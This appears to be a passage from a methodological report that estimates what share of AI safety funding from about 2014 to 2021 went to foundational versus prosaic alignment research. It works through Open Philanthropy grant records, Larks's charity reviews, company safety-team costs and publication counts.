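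The change over time is larger than this uncertainty. Non-profits accounted for all of Farquhar's technical spending in 2014, 70 percent in 2015 and 39 percent in 2016. The 2014 figure is slightly too high, because FHI did a little technical work that he seems to have counted as strategy. Non-profit spending rose every year, but companies and universities started from nothing and grew faster. Doubling the price per company researcher lowers the non-profit share to 54 percent in 2015 and 29 percent in 2016, so the decline doesn't depend on the price.

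The change in the non-profit share from 2015 to 2016 depends on how the university grants are dated. If the Future of Life Institute's awards for technical research were worth $3.3 million and are counted in full in 2015, the share rises from 29 percent to 53 percent instead of falling steeply.

Farquhar's forecast for 2017 shows the same difference between spending and awards. He expected technical research spending of $2.08 million by non-profits, almost exactly what MIRI spent, and only $5.66 million across the whole field. In March, a month after he published, Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million, and *A Genealogy of AI Safety* puts the foundation's technical awards for the year at $43.2 million. Much of that money was for later years, so the awards don't show that Farquhar was wrong about spending.

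The same dataset puts Open Philanthropy's technical awards in 2016 at $6.56 million, which coincidentally equals Farquhar's total for the whole field that year. His total counts money spent, including on strategy and outreach, while most of Open Philanthropy's awards that year went to CHAI, which had barely begun to hire.

### Researchers who moved to companies

Farquhar warned that his figures might overstate the field's growth, because several important researchers had left non-profits and universities for DeepMind and OpenAI, where they cost much more. In his figures, a lightly funded non-profit researcher who joined OpenAI would cost about ten times as much, without necessarily doing more work.

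Where researchers work can affect the foundational share of spending more than what they work on. In a hypothetical field, five people do foundational research at non-profits for $30,000 each, and five do prosaic research at companies for $300,000 each. Half of the researchers are foundational, but they receive only 9 percent of the money. If one foundational researcher moves to a company at the higher salary and continues the same research, the foundational share rises to 22 percent. If she switches to prosaic research when she moves, it falls to 6 percent.

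The actual difference in cost per researcher between MIRI and the companies was much smaller. MIRI's 2016 budget came to $250,000 per research fellow, which included other staff and overhead. MIRI had about 57 percent of the two groups' combined researchers and 52 percent of their combined spending. With the same researchers but a cost of $600,000 for each one at the companies, MIRI's share of the spending would drop to 35 percent.

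Farquhar added that a researcher might also be ten times more valuable at DeepMind than elsewhere. If so, the higher cost would reflect a real gain. Spending figures alone can't show whether this is true, so an estimate of the split should give researcher counts alongside dollars wherever those counts are available.

### Later totals for the field

Later estimates cover larger sums in less detail. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) puts funding for "potential risks from AI" at $40 million in 2019. 80,000 Hours gives career advice to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. It averaged Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2019 because the foundation often made grants covering three or more years. It then guessed that other donors gave $30 million a year to long-term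 causes and to the movement itself, and divided this sum among the causes based on its impressions. It called the results "extremely rough".

Averaging spreads a large grant over several years but doesn't show what the grant was for. Unless 80,000 Hours adjusted for it, a third of the OpenAI grant would add $10 million a year, a quarter of the total for AI. The 80,000 Hours figure is also hard to compare with Farquhar's because it measures donations, which exclude what companies paid their own safety teams, and has no separate line for technical research. Combining the two estimates in one series would show funding nearly quadrupling between 2017 and 2019, but part of that increase would come from the change in method.

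80,000 Hours also estimated that 430 of the movement's most engaged members worked on AI, and valued their labour at $100,000 a year each, or $43 million in total. The value per person is a third of Farquhar's figure for a company researcher. 80,000 Hours warned that its estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* that the world spent $10 million to $50 million on reducing risks from AI in 2020. MIRI's budget of about $7.4 million that year would be 74 percent of the low figure and 15 percent of the high one.

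McAleese's own totals are more precise because he built them from grant databases, and he removed Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund to avoid double counting. But his "Other" category combines the anonymous cryptocurrency gift to MIRI with a $25 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, so separating out even the largest gift MIRI received requires going back to the individual donations.

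## Classifying grants in Open Philanthropy's database

Open Philanthropy listed each of its awards in an online database, so anyone can try to sort them into prosaic and foundational research. This is difficult because the database has no field for the research agenda that a grant supported.

### What a record contains

Before it changed its name, Open Philanthropy listed each grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date. The focus area is the cause the grant supported, such as "Farm Animal Welfare" or "Potential Risks from Advanced AI".

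Many grants also have a page of explanation, but these pages vary widely in detail. Open Philanthropy wrote at length about the $500,000 it gave MIRI in 2016. It named the five papers and results it had reviewed, all from the agent foundations agenda, and noted that some staff had moved to machine learning. A coder could base a fairly good split on that page alone. For its 2021 grant to Redwood, which was almost nineteen times as large, Open Philanthropy described a new institution doing research to "better understand and make progress on AI alignment", a goal that would fit MIRI equally well.

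A staff member called the grant investigator looks into the proposal, and someone else writes the page explaining the grant. The investigator and usually the recipient then review it. These pages are good evidence of what a grant was officially for, but weaker evidence of what either side privately hoped to get from it.

Even the recipient's name can be a poor guide to what a grant funded. Open Philanthropy gave $100,000 through MIRI to AI Impacts, a group that studies strategic questions about AI. Longterm Wiki, which copies grant records, lists AI Impacts as the recipient, but a coder working from MIRI's accounts might count the money as MIRI's own. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, keeps its own list of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended. Its entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* records another $150,000,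 which MIRI did receive, in 2018, for stipends for programmers considering a move into AI safety. Neither grant paid for agent foundations, though both are small compared with MIRI's general support.

A grant's listed amount can change after the award. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* lists $2,652,500, which includes money added nine months later. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists $11,955,246 for CHAI and mentions an update in April 2024, more than three years after the award. That may be why other accounts put the grant at about $11 million. Because the total for a past year can differ between downloads made in different years, anyone using the list should record the download date.

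### The database under Coefficient Giving

In May 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reported more than 320 grants and $450 million in funding for the focus area. Six months later, Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, which now groups its grants into funds. Its AI fund is Navigating Transformative AI, and a copy of the fund's page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 reports more than 480 grants.

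The old grants seem to have moved to the new heading. The AI Impacts record on Longterm Wiki gives the new fund's name, followed by a description that still places the grant in the old focus area. The two headings may not cover exactly the same grants, however. Either new awards or a partial merger with neighbouring areas could account for the whole rise from 320 to 480. Anyone repeating an older analysis should first check that the new heading returns the same grants for the years before 2022.

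### Barnes's procedure

In 2024 Thomas Barnes spent a few hours sorting Open Philanthropy's AI grants by subject. He downloaded the full list, kept the grants in the AI focus area and separated policy from everything else. He then gave each remaining grant a subject, such as evaluations (testing what a model can do) or interpretability (trying to explain what happens inside one). Grants that fitted no single subject went under "Multiple" or "Other". He combined the subjects into five clusters: "Empirical", "Theory", "Forecasting & Evaluating", "Fieldbuilding" and "Other". He relied mostly on the grants' names and warned that there were definitely errors.

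He found $28 million of technical grants in 2024, 68 percent of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Without evaluations, the total fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a drop of 83 percent in two years. Much of that drop comes from excluding evaluations. The $28 million he had already found for 2024, including evaluations, is 45 percent of the 2022 total without them.

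The amounts that Barnes wrote out start in 2022. He called that year a peak, so he must have looked at earlier grants too, and nothing in his procedure ties it to later years. Seven AI grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2021 show how it would work on the earlier period:

| Grant title | Amount | What the title reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research — General Support | $9,420,000 | Nothing |
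| Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021) | $1,500,000 | Alignment, agenda unknown |
| University of Washington — Adversarial Robustness Research | $730,000 | Prosaic |
| Fund for Alignment Research — Language Model Misalignment | $425,800 | Prosaic |
| Georgetown University — Policy Fellowship (2021) | $246,564 | Policy |
| Mila — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence | $237,931 | Nothing |
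| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program | $195,000 | Little, unless the coder knows that MATS trains alignment researchers |

Removing the policy fellowship leaves $12.5 million. The coder can identify an agenda from the title for only two grants, which funded work on misaligned language models and on models that resist inputs designed to fool them, and which make up 9 percent of the money. A coder who also knows that Redwood experimented on language models can classify 85 percent. The result therefore depends mostly on what the coder knows about the organizations, and any mistake in labeling them carries over to the total.

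Filtering by focus area also misses some relevant grants. In 2021 Open Philanthropy filed the policy fellowship at Georgetown under AI, but $483,880 for policy fellowships at the University of Maryland under "Global Catastrophic Risks". It filed $400,000 for FHI's administration under a heading for building up the field. The same inconsistency appears in a list of grants from 2025, which has two for AI safety research at the University of Texas at Austin, one under AI with no amount and the other, for $885,000, under "Global Catastrophic Risks". This probably has little effect on the prosaic and foundational totals before 2022, since the largest technical recipients are in the AI focus area, but a coder should search the neighbouring headings as well.

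The procedure works worst for MIRI, whose grants from 2017, 2019 and 2020 are all titled "General Support". A coder who went by titles would put them under "Multiple" or "Other", leaving the main recipient of foundational money out of the "Theory" cluster. A coder who looked further would probably put MIRI under "Theory", along with any theoretical work on trained models.

A later list, Longterm Wiki, gives the recipient, amount and date of 2,625 grants by Coefficient Giving, but not their research agendas. The research tracks in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, also published later, cover too few grants to fill this gap.

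### The main awards

A few large grants make up most of Open Philanthropy's AI giving before 2022, so classifying only those can give a rough estimate of the split. The list starts in 2016 because the foundation's 2015 technical grants were small.

| Recipient | Year | Amount | Period | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2016 | $500,000 | not given | Half foundational, half prosaic |
| MIRI | 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | Foundational |
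| MIRI | 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Foundational |
| MIRI | 2020 | $7,703,750 | not given | Foundational |
| CHAI | 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 years | Mixed |
| CHAI | 2019 | $200,000 | 2 years | Mixed |
| CHAI | 2021 | $11,955,246 | 5 years | Mixed |
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30,000,000 | 3 years | Prosaic in part |
| Mila | 2017 | $2,400,000 | 4 years | Prosaic |
| Redwood | 2021 | $9,420,000 | not given | Prosaic |
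| Stanford | 2021 | $1,500,000 | not given | Prosaic |
| University of Washington | 2021 | $730,000 | not given | Prosaic |
| Fund for Alignment Research | 2021 | $425,800 | not given | Prosaic |
| CSET | 2019 | $55,000,000 | 5 years | Policy |
| CSET | 2021 | about $47,000,000 | not given | Policy |

CSET is Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Its 2021 figure is a rounded number from Larks's charity review of that year. The label for Stanford is a guess based on the kind of research that university computer science departments mostly do.

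MIRI received $14.6 million in the four grants listed, $7.7 million of it in 2020. CHAI received $17.7 million in three grants. Open Philanthropy funded the centre's launch in 2016, and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records a supplement for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The 2021 renewal was about twice as large as the other two grants combined.

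Mila is a machine learning institute in Montreal. Good Ventures assigned $1.6 million of Mila's $2.4 million to Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal, and $800,000 to Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University. Good Ventures described Bengio's group as one of the world's leading deep learning laboratories, so the grant can safely be labeled "prosaic" even though the record does not list the projects.

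The list leaves out Ought, the AI fellowships and some smaller university grants. Nearly all of these were either prosaic or too general to count as alignment research.

### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy (2017) granted OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Under the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, then the foundation's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this arrangement instead.

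Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, though it thought the money would probably do some good by itself. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, where there was promising work to do, as well as for the study of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to understand the field better and form relationships with top researchers. It thought that working closely with OpenAI was more likely to have the effect it wanted "than supporting any particular line of research". Classifying the full $30 million as prosaic alignment would therefore contradict Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for the grant.

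OpenAI's staffing supports the same conclusion. If it had 1.5 full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, the maximum consistent with Farquhar's figures, they would have cost $450,000 a year at his price per researcher, or 4.5 percent of Open Philanthropy's annual payment. The team grew over the next three years, so the right fraction for the whole grant is probably higher. One tenth seems a reasonable guess, though it could be off by a factor of two or three.

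Critics at the time also doubted that the grant was mainly about research. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else, which he thought was Open Philanthropy's public backing. He thought the grant only had to be large enough to overshadow the foundation's other AI safety grants, and by his count it exceeded all of them combined. The totals in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* support him on this point, since Open Philanthropy's technical awards for 2015 and 2016 total $7.75 million, about a quarter of what OpenAI received.

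Hoffman's account of the motives is speculation. Open Philanthropy gave other reasons for the size of the grant, including OpenAI's potential influence and its other large sources of funding. But a coder needs to know that neither account treats the $30 million as an estimate of what OpenAI's alignment research would cost.

### The AI fellowships

Open Philanthropy's AI fellowships raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. They fund doctoral students who want to work on the long-term effects of AI. In late 2021 Larks scanned the abstracts of publications by the fellows chosen in 2018 and 2019. More than half of these fellows had published nothing relevant to AI safety in 2019, 2020 or 2021. Only two had published a paper that he considered highly relevant.

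Larks understood that this was partly intentional, because Open Philanthropy did not mean the fellowships to be specific to AI safety. The foundation suggested to him that they were partly meant to build a community, but he found little evidence that fellows in the first two classes worked together. He judged only relevance, and only from abstracts, and some fellows may have turned to safety later. Even so, counting the fellowships in full would be a mistake. If a class cost $2 million, a coder who trusted the focus area would add all of it to the prosaic total, while one who followed Larks's scan would add less than $1 million.

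Barnes distinguished "direct" research, which tries to make systems safe today, from "investment" grants, which pay off through later work and include training and field-building. Investment money often has no clear agenda, and a coder can leave it out. This gives the same share as dividing it in proportion to the other grants. If 30 percent of research funding is foundational, assigning 30 percent of the training money to foundational work keeps the share at 30 percent. The share changes only if the training favoured one kind of research, as the fellowships probably did, since most doctoral students in AI work on machine learning.

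### The share under three denominators

The next table shows the foundational share of the main awards, calculated from the amounts listed above. It counts half of MIRI's 2016 grant and all of its later general support as foundational. Each row treats CHAI's $17.7 million differently. All other technical money counts as prosaic, including the whole OpenAI grant in the middle column.

| Part of CHAI's money counted as foundational | All AI grants ($178.8 million) | Technical grants ($76.8 million) | Technical grants without OpenAI ($46.8 million) |
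|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 19% | 31% |
| Half | 13% | 30% | 50% |
| All | 18% | 42% | 69% |

The same fifteen awards can give a foundational share of 8 percent or 69 percent. The shares of all AI grants are low because CSET received 57 percent of that total.

Leaving out the OpenAI grant gives a more accurate denominator, but it also excludes some real alignment research. Counting a tenth of the grant as prosaic gives 29, 47 and 64 percent for the three rows, only slightly below the figures in the last column. Counting the full grant, by contrast, changes the overall share a great deal.

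The CHAI rows are harder to choose between. Larks described CHAI's research as oriented towards machine learning. He also tagged papers by subject, and one of the first ten CHAI papers in his 2021 review is tagged "AgentFoundations". His tag is narrower than "foundational", since he filed work on inferring people's preferences under other headings even when it was theoretical. Still, this evidence suggests that the top row is closer to the truth than the bottom one. Counting a tenth of CHAI's money as foundational and a tenth of OpenAI's as prosaic gives a share of 32 percent.

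That figure is probably a little high. If the technical grants missing from the list came to another $15 million, all prosaic, it would fall to 25 percent. MIRI also spent some of its general support on things other than research. Open Philanthropy mentioned a summer fellows programme, workshops and internships among the plans for the 2019 grant. A foundational share of a quarter to a third seems reasonable for Open Philanthropy's technical awards from 2016 to 2021, if most of CHAI's work was prosaic. If half of CHAI's work was foundational, the share would be 36 to 47 percent.

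### How one or two grants can set a year's share

Shares for single years are much less reliable than shares for the whole period. In 2016, the grants to MIRI and CHAI totaled $6.06 million, or 92 percent of that year's technical total in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*. Splitting MIRI's grant evenly between prosaic and foundational work makes the foundational share of that $6.06 million 4 percent if all of CHAI's research was prosaic and 96 percent if all of it was foundational. In 2017, the listed technical awards went to MIRI, OpenAI and Mila, and MIRI's share was 10 percent with the OpenAI grant included and 61 percent without it.

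For the year to late 2021, Larks counted 26 Open Philanthropy grants for AI risk and two other relevant ones. He estimated that Open Philanthropy had given about $68.5 million to AI in that time, around 21 percent of its $324 million in grants for all causes. CSET received $47 million of the AI money and CHAI $12 million, together 86 percent. MIRI received no large grant from Open Philanthropy that year. The foundational share therefore depends almost entirely on how CHAI is classified, as the following calculation from Larks's figures shows. The calculation treats everything except CSET and CHAI as prosaic research.

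| Part of CHAI's money counted as foundational | All AI grants ($68.5 million) | Without CSET ($21.5 million) | Without CSET, with Redwood added ($30.9 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Half | 9% | 28% | 19% |
| All | 18% | 56% | 39% |

The last column adds Redwood's grant because Larks's total almost certainly leaves it out. CSET and CHAI account for $59 million of that total, which leaves $9.5 million. Redwood's $9.42 million would use up nearly all of the remainder, with hardly anything left for Stanford, the University of Washington and the other recipients. Open Philanthropy may not have posted the grant when Larks was writing. Adding it lowers the foundational share by about a third wherever that share is above zero.

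Larks's figures also cast doubt on the $81.7 million that *A Genealogy of AI Safety* gives for Open Philanthropy's technical grants in 2021. Larks's count, excluding CSET and adding Redwood, is only $30.9 million. The two periods don't match exactly, and each list may have grants that the other lacks, but the gap of about $51 million is close to the $47 million that CSET received. The simplest explanation is that the larger figure includes CSET. If so, dividing foundational grants by it would give their share of all AI grants for that year, not of technical grants alone.

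## Organization budgets and the annual charity reviews

Open Philanthropy's grants cover only one donor, while research organizations' budgets include money from every source. For the years after Farquhar's estimates, the best collection of these budgets is in the reviews Larks published near the end of each year from 2016 to 2021.

### How Larks worked

Larks wrote for people deciding where to donate. In 2016 he knew of assessments of single organizations but of nobody who had compared them. He set out to judge what each group had produced during the year and weigh it against what the group had spent, much as GiveWell does for global health charities or a securities analyst does for companies. (Larks had a background in institutional investment.)

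In the later reviews, a typical entry describes the organization, mentions anyone important who has joined or left, and summarizes some of its papers. It then gives the organization's spending for two years, its plan for the next year and its reserves.

He relied mainly on public information but also emailed the organizations a few questions and sent many of them drafts of their entries. Most of the financial figures therefore probably came from the organizations themselves. In 2021 he warned readers to assume that he might have a conflict of interest with any group he reviewed. This is a good reason to be cautious about his opinions of the research, but it matters less for spending figures that the organizations supplied.

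Larks published in December, so his figures for the current year were partly forecasts. In 2020 he reported that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative had spent $3.12 million that year and AI Impacts $300,000. A year later he put their 2020 spending at $2.8 million and $280,000, which is 10 percent and 7 percent less. The reviews also contain at least one apparent error in currency, because the 2020 review lists spending of £854,000 in 2019–20 for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge institute, while the 2021 review lists $854,000 for 2020. The institute did little technical research, so this doesn't affect the split, but it is a reason to compare each year's review with the next before copying the figures.

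In his first review, Larks asked every organization to publish a short document each year with a table of income and expenditure for the last three years, a projection for the next year, and the number of employees. Not all of them did, which is why most of the calculations below are necessary.

### MIRI, CHAI and Ought

MIRI, CHAI and Ought worked mainly on technical alignment and disclosed their spending in both of the last two reviews. The table gives their spending in millions of dollars, with totals and shares calculated from Larks's figures.

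| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 6.05 | 7.50 | about 7.5 |
| CHAI | 2.00 | 1.65 | 1.25 |
| Ought | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| Total | 9.25 | 10.35 | about 10.2 |
| MIRI's share | 65% | 72% | 74% |

Larks's figures for MIRI agree fairly well with MIRI's own. He reported $7.5 million for 2020, when MIRI expected to spend just over $7.4 million. The worst match is for 2017, when he reported roughly $1.9 million and MIRI later reported just under $2.1 million. His 2015 figure for MIRI, about $1.65 million, is also Farquhar's figure for all technical research at non-profits that year, but both men probably got it from MIRI, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

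MIRI's reported spending for 2017 to 2020 totals about $19 million, and subtracting the other three years leaves roughly $3.4 million for 2018. Its annual spending more than tripled between 2017 and 2020. MIRI files tax returns as an independent charity, and these could settle the remaining differences. CHAI is part of a public university and does not file its own.

Planned budgets are much less reliable than reported spending. In 2017 MIRI aimed to spend $3.5 million in 2019, but it spent 73 percent more. Ought planned to spend around $2.5 million in 2020 but spent less than half of that, because it hired slowly and ended its experiments with human participants. For 2021, MIRI planned $6.5 million, CHAI $2.2 million and Ought $1.4 million. Those plans would give MIRI a share of 64 percent, ten points below the share based on the spending they reported a year later. The pandemic accounts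 for much of CHAI's shortfall, but nobody could have corrected for it in advance.

CHAI's budget probably understates the cost of its research. Larks credited CHAI with papers by "associated academics", some at other universities, whose salaries may have come from elsewhere. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative also hired engineers and assistants for university groups, including CHAI. If a third of the initiative's $2.8 million in 2020 went to CHAI's research and doesn't appear in CHAI's figure, MIRI's share falls from 72 to 66 percent. The one-third figure is a guess, since the initiative also supported FHI, the Cambridge institute and several smaller groups.

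The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London group that studies conflict between AI systems among other subjects, is a borderline case. It spent about $1.1 million in 2020. The foundational share would be 75 percent if all of that spending were included as foundational and 66 percent if it were all included as prosaic. Some of the group's work was not technical, so the actual effect on the share would be smaller.

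MIRI spent some of its budget on things other than research. In 2020 it went over its planned budget partly because it set up places outside Berkeley where staff could live and work together during the pandemic. In 2021 it spent about as much as the year before, even though most of its engineers had left after MIRI announced that its main research program had largely failed. It also offered a prize for writing training data, which consisted of role-playing adventures that spell out every thought of the person running the game. That project was prosaic because its purpose was to train language models.

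MIRI's 2021 budget is therefore weaker evidence of foundational research than its 2020 budget. If half of the 2021 budget went to work with no settled agenda, excluding that half lowers the foundational share of the three budgets from 74 to 59 percent.

### The missing company teams

Even the 72 percent for 2020 is far too high to be the foundational share for the whole field. Larks gave no spending figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Redwood or ARC. FHI asked Larks to leave it out of the 2017 review, could not share its finances in 2020, and gave him no figures in 2021, when Oxford had temporarily stopped it from raising money.

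Most of the gaps exist because the reviews were written to advise donors. Larks thought individual donors could do little to support a safety team inside Google or OpenAI, so he had little reason to work out what one cost. Redwood and ARC weren't seeking money from the public. MIRI had long depended on individual donors, so it had good reason to answer his questions. A table built from what organizations told him will therefore overrepresent MIRI, and with it foundational research.

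To correct for this, one can estimate company spending from the number of safety researchers and the cost of each, as Farquhar did. If the companies employed *n* researchers at a cost of *c* million dollars each, MIRI's share of technical spending in 2020 was

**7.5 / (10.35 + *nc*).**

Nobody seems to have published *n* for 2018 to 2021. The head counts in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* stop at the end of 2016, with perhaps four to seven researchers, and McAleese's estimate of $32 million a year covers a later period. The figures for 2020 should fall between the two. The numbers of researchers in the next table are assumptions chosen to cover that range. The table uses the same low and high costs as the earlier test of Farquhar's estimate for 2016.

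| Company safety teams in 2020 | Company spending | Technical total | MIRI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | $0 | $10.35 million | 72% |
| Low: 15 researchers at $300,000 | $4.5 million | $14.85 million | 51% |
| Middle: 30 researchers at $450,000 | $13.5 million | $23.85 million | 31% |
| High: 50 researchers at $600,000 | $30 million | $40.35 million | 19% |

MIRI's share drops below half once the companies spend more than $4.65 million. That would pay for 15 researchers at the low estimate of cost per person, but only seven at the high one. The low estimate assumes little growth after 2016, while the high one is close to McAleese's figure for later and larger teams, so the true figure is probably nearer the middle. A head count from DeepMind and OpenAI would narrow the range more than further argument about the cost per person.

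The other omissions are smaller. If FHI spent a hypothetical $5 million in 2020 and 15 percent of it went to technical research, including that research would lower MIRI's share by less than three percentage points, even with the low estimate for companies. Grants to individuals also matter little. The Long-Term Future Fund gave out about $1.5 million in 2020, and Larks estimated that around two-thirds was for AI. Some of that money went to foundational work and would not appear in any organization's budget, such as $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy.

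An estimate for 2021 also has to include Anthropic, Redwood and ARC. Most of OpenAI's safety team left in December 2020, many of them to found Anthropic, and Christiano left to found ARC. Combining an old head count for OpenAI with a new one for Anthropic therefore counts the same people twice. If the companies spent between $6 million and $36 million on safety in 2021, Redwood and ARC together spent between $2 million and $9 million, and all of MIRI's spending was foundational, MIRI's share would be between 14 and 41 percent. The spending ranges are again assumptions. The shares are lower than in 2020 because there were more organizations to count, while MIRI's spending stayed about the same.

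Measuring spending instead of awards has the advantage that the result depends much less on how CHAI is classified. Counting all of CHAI's money as foundational raised the foundational share of Open Philanthropy's technical awards, excluding the OpenAI grant, from 31 to 69 percent. Doing the same with CHAI's spending raises the share in the middle estimate for 2020 only from 31 to 38 percent, because CHAI received large grants but spent them slowly.

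### MIRI's other donors

Open Philanthropy's awards from 2016 to 2021 suggested a foundational share of a quarter to a third, far below MIRI's 72 percent of the three budgets. Part of the difference arises because Larks's figures omit some prosaic groups that received awards, such as Redwood and Mila. Most of the rest comes from MIRI's other donors.

According to Larks's 2017 review, Open Philanthropy planned to pay for roughly half of MIRI's budget, and it appears to have done so. MIRI spent about $28.3 million from 2016 to 2021 (this total uses MIRI's own figure for 2017 and the estimate above for 2018). Open Philanthropy awarded it $14.6 million over the same period, equal to 52 percent of that spending. Other donors and MIRI's savings had to cover the remaining $13.7 million, or more if MIRI had not spent all of its last award by the end of 2021.

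Larks complained in 2020 that Open Philanthropy sometimes limited itself to 50 or 60 percent of what a charity needed, which left other donors to cover the rest or let good projects go unfunded. Because of this limit, the size of a grant to MIRI reflects MIRI's budget as well as Open Philanthropy's opinion of the research. A donor that pays half the cost of one organization and the whole cost of another may value their work equally.

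The earlier estimate of the foundational share was 32 percent, or $16.1 million of $49.8 million. Adding MIRI's other $13.7 million to both amounts raises the share to 47 percent. The new figure is rough because it adds spending to awards, and CHAI will have spent much of its 2021 award in later years.

The 47 percent also leaves out companies' spending on their own safety teams. If companies spent $28.6 million over the six years, or just under $5 million a year, the share would fall back to 32 percent. Farquhar put company spending at $1.6 million for 2016, and the middle estimate for 2020 is $13.5 million, so an average of $5 million is quite plausible. The share in Open Philanthropy's awards may therefore be close to the share for the whole field, but only because other donors' funding for MIRI happened to offset company spending on prosaic research. The two might not offset each other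 in a given year.

### Publications as a cross-check

Research output provides a check on the estimated funding split that doesn't depend on anyone's accounts. If a third of the money went to foundational research, one might expect about a third of the papers to be foundational, unless one kind of paper costs much more than the other.

The simplest count, shown in the next table, uses Larks's topic tags. He called his choice of tags unscientific and warned that a paper might fit more than one. "Other technical tags" covers amplification, inverse reinforcement learning, value learning and similar subjects, but not strategy, policy, forecasting, game theory or general overviews.

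| | 2020 review | 2021 review |
|---|---|---|
| Items tagged "AgentFoundations" | 6 | 5 |
| Of these, items from MIRI | 2 | 1 |
| Items with other technical tags | 22 | 19 |
| "AgentFoundations" as a share of both | 21% | 21% |

The foundational share stayed at 21 percent partly because Larks changed how he labeled papers. In 2020 he gave the "AgentFoundations" tag to two papers from the Center on Long-Term Risk about cooperation between AI systems. In 2021 he tagged four papers from the same group, on closely related questions, as "GameTheory", which he had not used in the 2020 review. He made the same change for FHI's work on diagrams of cause and effect. If all six "GameTheory" papers in the 2021 review count as foundational, that year's share is 37 percent.

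The table also shows that MIRI, which had most of the foundational money, produced little of the published foundational work. In 2021 the other four items came from CHAI, AI Impacts and two researchers whom Larks listed outside any organization. The 2020 review summarizes three pieces from MIRI, which spent $7.5 million that year, and ten from CHAI, which spent $1.65 million. That is $2.5 million per piece for MIRI and $165,000 per piece for CHAI.

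Most of MIRI's work was private, so we can't conclude that it was fifteen times less productive. Larks also covered only a sample of CHAI's many papers, so a complete count would make the ratio more extreme without adding any information about MIRI.

Even for public work, the result depends on what counts as a publication. When Larks asked MIRI for its main 2017 achievements, it pointed him to a series of posts on its own research forum, including a solution to a problem about how agents can stably model each other. He decided not to count the posts until the researchers had written them up as papers. Under that rule, 2017 looked like a poor year for MIRI after a strong 2016. He admitted that if the posts counted, MIRI would look much more productive and might even have been speeding up. In later years he also summarized blog posts and published conversations, so a data series built from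 his entries would count different kinds of work in earlier and later years.

In *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review*, Alex Flint praised Larks for not simply counting papers. Flint cared about what he called depth, meaning technical work that really advances the understanding of how to build beneficial AI. He thought it would be very hard, even years later, to say which research from 2012 or 2018 had done so. He also suspected that more research and more researchers would, by default, make deep work harder, because most people find it difficult to ignore noise. If he was right, a rising number of papers on one side of the split is poor evidence of progress there.

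Citations may be an improvement because they give more weight to papers that other researchers used. Riedel and Deibel built a bibliographic database of AI safety research in 2020, and Larks reported some of its rankings for 2016 to 2020. CHAI had the second-most citations in technical safety. Larks listed both MIRI and OpenAI as third, so either they tied or one entry is mistaken. CHAI ranked above MIRI even though MIRI spent several times as much in 2019 and 2020.

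Citation counts are themselves biased towards prosaic work. A paper on inverse reinforcement learning can be cited by thousands of machine learning researchers who have no interest in alignment, while few people outside MIRI's circle had reason to cite its work on logical uncertainty. Older papers have also had more time to collect citations. MIRI's high position may be due in good part to what it published in 2016, before it stopped releasing most of its research.

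In 2022, Kirchner and colleagues instead used software to sort alignment writing into clusters of similar texts. This avoids relying on one reader's choice of tags, but it groups texts by their language, so the clusters need not match the definitions of prosaic and foundational research. A theoretical post about trained models could easily be grouped with a post about idealized agents. The method also measures how much people wrote, so a prolific blogger may count for more than a large team that publishes one paper.

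These counts leave out MIRI's private research. An engineer who worked on it from 2018 to 2020 added three years of salary to MIRI's budget but no tagged paper, citation or clustered text. The counts must therefore understate foundational work in those years, and nobody can say by how much without knowing what MIRI would have published under a different policy. When the program ended, Larks wrote that the news did not significantly change his opinion of MIRI, because he had never given it much credit for research he couldn't see. That is a sensible rule for a donor choosing between charities, but a funding estimate has to include those salaries.

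## Double counting, multi-year grants and unspent money

Money for alignment research often passes through several organizations before anyone spends it, and each may record it. The same dollar can appear in a donor's grants, in an intermediary's awards and, two years later, in a university's accounts. All three records can be correct, but adding them counts the dollar three times. Using a single record avoids this, but may still put the dollar in the wrong year or under the wrong name.

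### Regranted money

The Future of Life Institute awarded Elon Musk's $10 million gift to researchers in 2015. Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* dates the start of their spending to 2016. An estimator can count each dollar as Musk's gift, the institute's award or the researchers' spending, but has to choose one to avoid double counting.

The institute also passed on money from Musk and Open Philanthropy to SAIRC, a centre for AI strategy at Oxford. Any dollar of SAIRC's budget could appear three times, in the original donor's giving, the institute's awards and FHI's spending. Farquhar listed SAIRC once, as an FHI project. The denominator used here excludes strategy research, so counting SAIRC under FHI or the institute doesn't affect the split. But a coder who saw only a payment from the institute's research programme could easily mistake it for technical funding.

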